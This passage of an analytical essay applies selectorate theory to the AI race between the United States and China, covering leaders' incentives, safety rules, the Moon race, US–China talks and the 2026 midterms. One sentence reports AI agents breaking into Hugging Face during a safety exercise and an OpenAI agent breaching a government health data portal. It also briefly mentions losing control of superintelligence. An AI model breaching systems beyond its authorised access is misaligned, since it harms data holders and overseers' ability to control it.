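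The prize may differ for the leader and her voters. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, would give the people controlling it unprecedented power at home. In selectorate terms, a leader with that power might no longer need a large coalition. She would gain from this, but her present supporters would have good reason to fear it. If the gain raised her B from 1 to 2, her threshold with s at 0 would fall from 0.76 to 0.59, and voters who foresaw the result should want her to stay out of the race.

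### The risk of a shared disaster

An AI race could also harm the winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that at most one side can win, that the winner may not be the United States, and that humanity could lose control of the technology. The risk of losing control is part of c for a leader deciding whether to enter.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a state that races instead of pausing runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. They base the figure on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. As a rough illustration, suppose that entering adds a 15 percent risk of a disaster twice as bad for the leader as winning would be good. This raises c by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5.

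| Share of the cost borne by staying out (s) | Large-coalition leader's threshold | Small-coalition leader's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Both leaders are more cautious than before at every value of s. But their thresholds now cross at 0.5 instead of 0.8, so a smaller political penalty for staying out is enough to make the large-coalition leader the bolder of the two. A smaller prize would also lower the crossing point, which depends only on the ratio of c to B.

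Only the risk that the leader herself adds should count, because staying out won't remove the danger if a rival is going to race anyway. If her entry raised the overall risk from 15 to 20 percent, c would rise by 0.1 instead of 0.3. A danger that threatens everyone therefore deters the second competitor less than it deters the first.

Fear of losing office could even lead a leader to enter a race that isn't worth winning. With c at 1.2, the expected cost is greater than the prize, and neither leader enters if staying out carries no penalty. If staying out carries the same penalty as losing, the large-coalition leader enters when the chance of winning is at least 0.35, while the small-coalition leader needs a chance of at least 0.86. At even odds, only the large-coalition leader enters, because it is her best chance of keeping her job.

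A race could also lead to war. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would bring the decisive military advantage that makes it so valuable, a rival that saw a project nearing success would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories behind it.

James Fearon disputes that assumption in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He expects that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The rival could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons, and the attacker could not test its plan beforehand. If he is right, B is smaller than supporters of racing suppose, and so is the danger of an attack to stop the winner. Leaders might still act on the larger estimates if they believed them, a problem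 that Karl Mueller emphasizes in the same collection.

### Holding back together or alone

The value of s also depends on what the rival does. If both sides stay out, voters have no defeat to punish. Suppose s is 0 in that case but rises to 0.8 if the rival enters, and c is 0.5 either way. Suppose also that a leader has an 80 percent chance of success when racing alone and a 50 percent chance against an equal rival.

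The large-coalition leader needs odds of 0.85 to race alone, so she holds back if her rival does. If her rival enters, she needs odds of only 0.29, so she enters too. Two large-coalition leaders could therefore both hold back or both race, and in either case neither would want to change course alone. A small-coalition leader needs odds of 0.64 to race alone and 0.41 to race against a rival, so he enters in both cases, and a large-coalition rival then enters too.

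Katzke and Futerman call the first of these situations a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. They base this conclusion on the dangers of the race itself, without considering voters. They argue that states could escape the dilemma by agreeing on ways to verify that nobody is building a superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues also find that a state is more willing to pause if its rival pauses too. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing makes a state more likely to win but less likely to win safely. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. The model's formulas then imply that a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. To pause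 while its rival races, it must think a disaster would be at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

In this model, public alarm matters because it raises the perceived harm from a disaster. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Selectorate theory suggests that voters who fear the technology may also punish a leader less for staying out, which lowers s. But the poll doesn't show how voters would react if a rival moved ahead.

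Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each nation as a single rational actor. They point out that the governing party in the United States also plays its own game to keep the presidency, with an election every four years. The choices it makes to win the next election may conflict with the country's long-term interests. Selectorate theory offers one way to model that second game, but doing so would require evidence about s that nobody has yet collected.

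### Who pays for the race

The prediction about effort has different problems. It depends on the condition v > R/W, where v is what victory is worth to each supporter and R/W is each supporter's equal share of the leader's spare resources.

In an AI race, much of the money was never the leader's to hand out. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe early AI development as heavily market-based, although they expect national strategy to shape it more in future. If firms pay a share f of the cost, the coalition size at which effort becomes worthwhile falls to

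W = (1 − f)R / v.

With R at 1,000,000 and v at 10, that size was originally 100,000. It falls to 10,000 if firms pay 90 percent and to 1,000 if they pay 99 percent. The ruler of the one-party state, who needs a thousand supporters, would then be at the threshold for racing as hard as any democrat. Private investment therefore weakens the link between coalition size and effort, because even a leader with few supporters has to take little from them. It still has some cost to both leaders, because their governments could have taxed the money.

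A leader may contribute in other ways, such as by approving power stations, setting aside land and water, or relaxing safety rules. Clancy and Naugle's model treats chips, electricity, water and skilled workers as separate limits on growth, each of which takes time to expand. A government therefore can't mobilize for an AI race as quickly as it can call up military reserves. If it suddenly spends more, it may have chips but not enough electricity to run them.

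Relaxing safety rules doesn't work like spending money, because safety is itself a public good. Suppose that dropping a rule raises the chance of winning by q but costs every citizen h in added danger. Supporters approve when

qv > h.

Coalition size has disappeared from the condition. Safety and victory both go to everyone, so dividing a budget among more people makes no difference.

The difference between the two leaders returns if they can pass some of the extra profits to their supporters. If these payments total G and are split among W supporters, the supporters approve of dropping the rule when qv + G/W > h. If v is 10, q is 0.2 and h is 3, an ordinary citizen gains 2 from the better odds and loses 3 in safety. If G is 10,000, each of the one-party ruler's thousand supporters also receives 10, which more than covers the loss. Each of the democratic leader's ten million supporters receives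 only 0.001, so they still oppose dropping the rule.

Selectorate theory predicts that leaders with large coalitions will spend more public money on the race but may be less willing to give up safety to get ahead. An autocrat might spend less and be more willing to give up safety. Neither has a political reason to consider the danger to people in other countries, since those people are not in either leader's coalition.

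### Can voters tell who is ahead?

The effort model also assumes that supporters know the outcome before deciding whether to keep the leader. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that governments may be very unsure what their rivals' AI can do, and that this period of uncertainty could be more dangerous than the arrival of the technology. Voters are likely to know even less. They can see new products and large building projects, but these are a poor guide to military advantage.

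The tabletop game Intelligence Rising, in which players represent governments and AI companies trying to develop transformative AI, gives some idea of how politics might affect a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. In the games, governments and the public were usually still reacting to the last generation of AI when the next one arrived, and American elections disrupted long-term strategy. The evidence is the facilitators' recollections, and players do not face real voters, so the findings suggest what could go wrong but not how often it would.

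As in war, poor information raises the coalition size at which a leader will make the effort, while private money lowers it. If supporters credited their leader with only a tenth of the value of winning and firms paid 90 percent of the cost, the two effects would cancel out and the required size would stay at 100,000.

An AI race may also have no finish line. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that it has none and that leads don't last, because knowledge spreads through publications, copied methods, departing employees and theft. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

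If victory is worth 10 to each voter when the lead lasts a full four-year term, a lead of four months is worth about 0.83. Effort is then worthwhile only for a coalition of 1.2 million or more. Leads can last much longer in some technologies. Arbel and Tokson mention that countries or companies have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. An AI that could rapidly improve itself might also give its owner a lasting lead, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow that improvement.

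Short leads should also make staying out less harmful, because a country that waits can catch up later. But this affects the choices of leaders and voters only if they believe it. Arbel and Tokson worry that the idea of a race may be self-fulfilling, as each country's investment looks like a threat to the other. A leader who persuades her voters that second place would be a catastrophe raises her own s in the entry formula, which makes it harder for her to stop.

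The evidence that democracies try harder than other states comes mostly from wars, so it is also a poor match for a competition without an end. A rivalry over AI that lasts for decades might resemble an uneasy peace more than a war.

### The race to the Moon

The closest historical case is the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union to land people on the Moon. John F. Kennedy, who had won the 1960 election by only 118,550 votes out of more than 68 million, did not enter it out of enthusiasm. *The Kennedy Perspective on Space* describes him as having little direct interest in the space programme. According to John Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, it was unclear when he took office in January 1961 whether he would keep NASA, the American space agency, as an organization with large programmes of its own.

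On 12 April 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Within days, an American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs failed. On 20 April, in *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it. He also asked whether any other programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

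This is close to the question a leader asks in the entry model, but Kennedy was also choosing which race to run. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, answered in his *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator* that in orbital flight the United States was trying to do in under three years what the Soviets had worked on for seven. He doubted the Soviets had a great head start on a Moon landing, which he thought the United States might attempt in 1967. He put the cost at about $33 billion, according to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*.

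Johnson's reply of 28 April, *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), identified a moon landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project that the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun agreed in a letter to Johnson the next day (1961) that the country had "an excellent chance" of landing first. A landing required a far more powerful rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead in existing rockets mattered less.

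Kennedy's choice fits both parts of the revised entry argument. Staying out had become less attractive because support for a landing grew after Gagarin's flight. Before the flight, many people had thought a landing was too expensive, as the Digital Public Library of America recounts in *International Politics*. Kennedy also looked for a contest with good odds. A leader under pressure to compete can still be selective if she can choose the goal of the contest.

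American effort in the space race rose quickly and then fell before the race was over. NASA received less than 1 percent of federal spending in 1961, about 4.4 percent in 1966, and about 2.3 percent in 1969, the year of the Moon landing. The rise looks like the mobilization that the theory predicts for a large-coalition leader. The share may have fallen because NASA had already paid for the rockets and launch sites, so another dollar would have bought less progress. It may also have fallen because voters and Congress had come to care more about the war in Vietnam and programmes at home.

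The Soviet government approved a programme to land a cosmonaut on the Moon only in August 1964, and it divided its resources between competing design bureaus. Its N1 rocket failed on all four test flights. A late and divided effort fits the prediction for a small-coalition leader, but the Soviet economy was also much smaller than the American one. The same political system had earlier put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, so an observer comparing the two systems in April 1961 would have concluded that the autocracy was trying harder.

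Soviet leaders had another advantage in defeat. For two decades, until 1989, their government denied that it had been trying to land a cosmonaut on the moon, and citizens can't easily blame a leader for losing a race he never admitted to entering. An American president who had publicly promised a landing, as Kennedy did in May 1961, could not have escaped blame this way.

On 20 September 1963, Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. He was a large-coalition leader already well into a contest, so the offer counts against the idea that such leaders cannot stop once they have begun. But Congress responded by barring NASA from spending that year's funds on a joint landing without congressional consent. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not accepted the offer when Kennedy was assassinated in November, and the race continued.

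The moon race involved only one democracy and one autocracy, so it cannot separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of wealth, engineering or luck. The prize was also harmless, since the Soviet Union lost prestige when American astronauts landed first but was no less safe. Haste killed people, including three astronauts who died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967, but it did not endanger people in other countries. Kennedy could therefore speed up without adding much to c, and Khrushchev could wait three years without risking his country's survival.

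The Moon race also fit the effort model unusually well. The American government paid for its side, both countries knew what counted as winning, and hundreds of millions of people watched the landing on television. A president who spent public money on the race could expect voters to see the result. In an AI race, firms may pay most of the cost, the lead may change hands within months, and voters may never be sure that anyone has won.

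## How governments have behaved in the competition over AI

The United States and China lead the competition to build advanced AI. An American president needs the support of tens of millions of voters, while China's leader depends on a small group of senior party officials. The two governments' actions since 2025 are therefore a first, though weak, test of selectorate theory on AI. The table sets out in advance what the theory predicts for a leader with a large winning coalition (W).

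| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| She weighs the odds before entering | Democracies with poor odds stay out, while autocracies with similar odds enter | Democracies enter with poor odds |
| She commits a larger share of national resources | Her government spends more, relative to GDP, than an autocratic rival | It spends the same share or less |
| She tries harder after a setback | New money soon follows a rival's advance | Spending stays flat or falls |
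| She settles when the odds are even | Both sides limit their programmes when neither has a clear lead | Both keep racing at even odds |
| She protects safety rules | Her government keeps rules that slow development | It removes them to get ahead |

The prediction about settling is strongest for two democracies, but under the earlier thresholds it also applies to a democracy and an autocracy if both judge the odds correctly. The last row applies the earlier argument about relaxing safety rules.

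### Who has tried to lead

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which promised to remove regulations, make it easier to build data centres and power stations, and persuade allies to use American technology. American companies already had most of the leading models and designed the best chips, so the country had a good chance of winning, as the theory predicts for contests that democratic leaders choose. But the government never had to decide whether to enter the race, as a president does before a war. Companies had been competing for years, and the government was deciding how much to help them.

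China's government committed itself earlier and with worse odds. Its 2017 national AI plan set a goal of leading the world by 2030, although American companies and universities were then well ahead. The entry formula predicts that a leader who risks little by losing will enter a contest despite such odds. Still, a goal thirteen years away isn't much of a gamble, because a government can quietly revise it.

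Most other democracies have chosen a narrower role. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Britain set up an institute to test powerful models and has relied heavily on American companies for investment. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024 but also wants to build its own large computing centres. The theory can explain why countries with poor odds of winning hold back, and why their voters don't mind, since an American lead is not a defeat for Britain in the way a Chinese lead might be for the United States.

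But the United Arab Emirates, whose rulers don't depend on voters, made a similar choice to Britain's when it agreed in May 2025 to host a very large data centre campus built with American companies and chips. A country's size and access to chips may therefore explain these choices better than its leader's coalition does.

### What the spending figures can show

The next table lists some of the main sums that governments and companies announced.

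| | Public money | Private money |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $3.3 billion requested for civilian AI research in fiscal year 2025 | About $85 billion in capital spending planned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, for 2025 (July 2025) |
| China | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) for a national AI investment fund (January 2025) | 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years from Alibaba (February 2025) |
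| European Union | €20 billion for large AI computing centres (February 2025) | €150 billion pledged by investors and companies over five years (February 2025) |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for the government's AI plan (June 2025) | £31 billion promised by American technology companies (September 2025) |

Each of these sums measures something slightly different. The American public figure covers one year of civilian research and leaves out the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, much of it for drones. China's fund will invest over several years, and its figure leaves out support from local governments and state banks. Alphabet's spending also pays for data centres that run its search engine and video site. Some of the other private sums are only promises.

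Small changes in how we count government funding can reverse the comparison between the United States and China. The American research request was about 0.01 percent of GDP. China's fund is about 0.04 percent of its GDP if we count it all in one year, but 0.004 percent if we spread it over ten. Adding the Pentagon's request would make the American share about five times as large.

The difference in private money is much clearer. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, or about 0.4 and 0.05 percent of GDP. Investors, not the president, chose to spend most of the American money, so the gap may show only that the United States has larger capital markets and more successful technology companies, rather than that a democracy is making the greater effort.

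Low federal spending doesn't refute the prediction about effort either, because democracies also tend to have lighter defence burdens in peacetime. Continued low spending would count more strongly against the theory if American leaders and voters came to see AI as an urgent national contest.

### What followed DeepSeek's success

The United States came closest to a setback in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its rival to OpenAI's o1. President Donald Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The day after the release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, but they must have prepared it beforehand. In May the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half while protecting its AI research. The administration seems to have responded to DeepSeek mainly by making it easier for companies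 to operate, rather than by spending more public money.

A government can also improve its odds by holding its rival back. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Most of the cost of these controls falls on chipmakers that lose sales, and taxpayers pay almost nothing, so the condition for war effort is little help in predicting who will use them.

Trump has both tightened and loosened the controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and that summer it allowed them again. In December he said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A leader who cared only about winning the race would be unlikely to make that deal, unless he thought the sales would keep China dependent on American chips.

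The controls tightened again in November 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive to be a Chinese asset. She had worked for a data centre company already accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Members of both parties then called for stricter controls.

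On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Trump had put off tougher limits before a visit to China, saying he didn't want to insult his hosts. He also suggested that Nvidia could sell China its better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

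The rule increased the administration's effort in a sense, but it followed a political embarrassment at home, not a Chinese advance. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that China had ordered few H200s and was probably many years behind in chips. If he believed that, the administration was not reacting to a rival that had caught up.

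### Talking to China without slowing down

By September 2026 several leaders of AI companies were calling for slower development, but Trump refused. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In American official statements, the new term therefore means AI in general.

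In the same month, Trump agreed to regular talks with China. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments published almost identical commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They promised to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in or by November, and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents.

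Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a speech in which Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human judgment. Neither government promised to build less AI or to build it more slowly.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who said that even this channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. He added that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. The article mentions two that could have qualified. Hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

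Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xi urged both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle AI. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he also said both he and Xi wanted regulations.

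Neither side gave up any part of its programme, so none of this is the settlement that the theory predicts at even odds, though the odds may not have been even. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. If both governments think they can win, overconfidence may be keeping them from a settlement.

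The talks could even prolong the race, because a reliable warning channel would reduce the risk of a disaster but not the value of winning, and so give both leaders one less reason to stop. The channel is still worth having, but it is poor evidence that either side wants to leave the race.

### Safety rules at home

The Trump administration has also tried to remove American states' AI rules, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard. By late November, Congress had not passed a law overriding state rules.

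This is the opposite of what the theory predicts for a large-coalition leader. Other American leaders who depend on voters behaved more as it predicts. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, at least 22 elected officials, mostly Democrats, called for regulation within a day. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (thinkbigpicture, 2026) adds that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced new AI safeguards the next day. Leaders in the same democracy thus took opposite positions, which the sizes of their coalitions don't explain.

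China doesn't fit the prediction neatly either. Since 2023 its government has required companies to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment before release, although the theory predicts that a small-coalition leader will care less about public safety. But these rules also control what the chatbots say about politics, which helps the party keep power. That matters a great deal to Xi's coalition, whether or not it makes anyone else safer.

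### What people say they want

Americans seem to prefer safety to speed when pollsters ask them to choose. In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 adults in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent wanted development as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The earlier poll on superintelligence is consistent with this, but neither poll measured how people would judge a president who let China take the lead.

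*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides more detailed evidence on attitudes to AI as a source of national power. For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 in each of China, Taiwan, the United States, the United Kingdom and five European Union countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to using a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

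On average, people in all nine countries leaned towards accepting military AI. They were least willing to accept the system that kills without human intervention, and in the United Kingdom its average rating of 3.89 fell just below the middle of the scale. The strongest predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on the scale measuring that belief went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for each point on a scale of willingness to use military force.

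Survey respondents who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that these respondents may think a powerful technology is necessary because other states are developing it. If so, alarm about AI could make it politically harder for leaders to stay out of a race. But the researchers also suggest that some people simply see AI as important, for good and ill, and a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

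Jungherr and colleagues asked people in China and in democracies whether uses of AI were appropriate. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support. If opinion is that similar, large differences in policy would have to come from something else, such as how leaders hold office, which would fit selectorate theory. However, the researchers did not ask whether a government should race to develop these uses of AI or what should happen to a leader who fell behind.

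### AI and the 2026 midterm elections

The congressional elections of November 2026 gave voters their first real chance to punish politicians over AI. Democrats won large majorities in both houses after a campaign in which many of them attacked data centres and the AI industry. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cautions that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and some were outright bans while others only required approval or changed zoning rules.

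Polls differ on how much AI mattered to the result. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both results could be right, because a voter can call AI a major factor alongside prices, corruption and the state of democracy without choosing it as the main one.

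Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports on an August survey of 1,000 American adults. It found that 65 percent opposed data centres in their own communities, including 52 percent of Republicans. Opponents preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 percent to 25, and they were still more likely to intend to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This doesn't prove that data centres changed many votes, because people who already liked a Democratic candidate may have adopted that candidate's view of data centres. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections.

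The reasons people gave were mostly about local effects. In the August survey, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills, while 13 percent broadly distrusted AI and its industry. A voter can want the United States to beat China and still want the data centres, which need electricity and water, to be built in another town. A national lead in AI is a public good, so a town that refuses a data centre benefits from the lead as much as a town that accepts one.

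Texas shows how quickly this opposition could change a politician's position. Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new data centre permits. Gina Hinojosa, his Democratic opponent, said the halt was "in name only" and defeated him. Abbott's reversal fits the theory that leaders follow the supporters they need. His defeat is weaker evidence for it, because Republicans lost almost every statewide race in Texas.

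The elections suggest that a politician can lose votes by supporting the AI race, at least where voters can see its downsides. They don't show whether staying out of the AI race would have been politically safer, because the United States was still ahead and nobody had let China win.

### Company money, fear of China and the president's own views

Company lobbying might instead explain the administration's policies. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, also mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Brockman and the investors' firm also back Leading the Future, a group that wants one national set of AI rules. Donors like these have a clear interest in overriding state laws.

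The AI industry's money could not save many Republicans in November, but its lobbying may work earlier, in the primaries. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, including $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who then lost. Other legislators may have become more cautious as a result. Rival groups that favour stricter rules, including one that Anthropic backs, also spent heavily, so the industry was divided.

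Fear of China explains the limits on chip sales better than lobbying does, since Nvidia would rather sell to everyone, but it doesn't explain the sales of H200s well. A leader's own beliefs can also matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes experts who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world, those who expect humanity to lose control of it, and those who expect AI to replace much human work without overturning the existing order. In the entry formula, the first belief means an enormous prize and the second an enormous cost. Two presidents with the same coalition could therefore make opposite choices about whether to enter. Trump has called AI "almost completely good", which suggests that he thinks the cost is low.

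The next table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits some of the main observations.

| Observation | Coalition size | Company lobbying | Fear of China | Trump's own views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small federal research budget, large private spending | Unclear | Fits | Poor fit | Fits |
| Attempts to override state AI laws | Poor fit | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| H200 sales to China | Unclear | Fits | Poor fit | Fits |
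| Limits on remote access to chips | Unclear | Poor fit | Fits | Unclear |
| Abbott's halt to data centre permits | Fits | Poor fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |

Trump's views fit several rows partly because it is easy to infer a president's beliefs from his actions. They are a weak explanation unless he stated them before he acted. Coalition size works best as an explanation for Abbott, who was facing an election. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so voters can punish his party but cannot remove him, and the theory predicts less about what he will do.

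More observations of the same two governments would not help us much in choosing between explanations if every explanation predicts them. Suppose coalition size and fear of China are equally likely to be driving American policy. If coalition size would lead to tighter chip controls 80 percent of the time and fear of China 90 percent of the time, seeing tighter controls only lowers the chance that coalition size is the right explanation from 50 to 47 percent.

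Besides the size of their leaders' coalitions, the United States and China also differ in wealth, technology, alliances and much else. The best comparison would be between leaders of the same country who faced similar odds but depended on different numbers of people, and such a case is unlikely to exist. A change of president will at least help separate the effects of Trump's own views from those of the office. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, may show sooner whether politicians who won by criticizing the AI industry will slow it down once they have the power.
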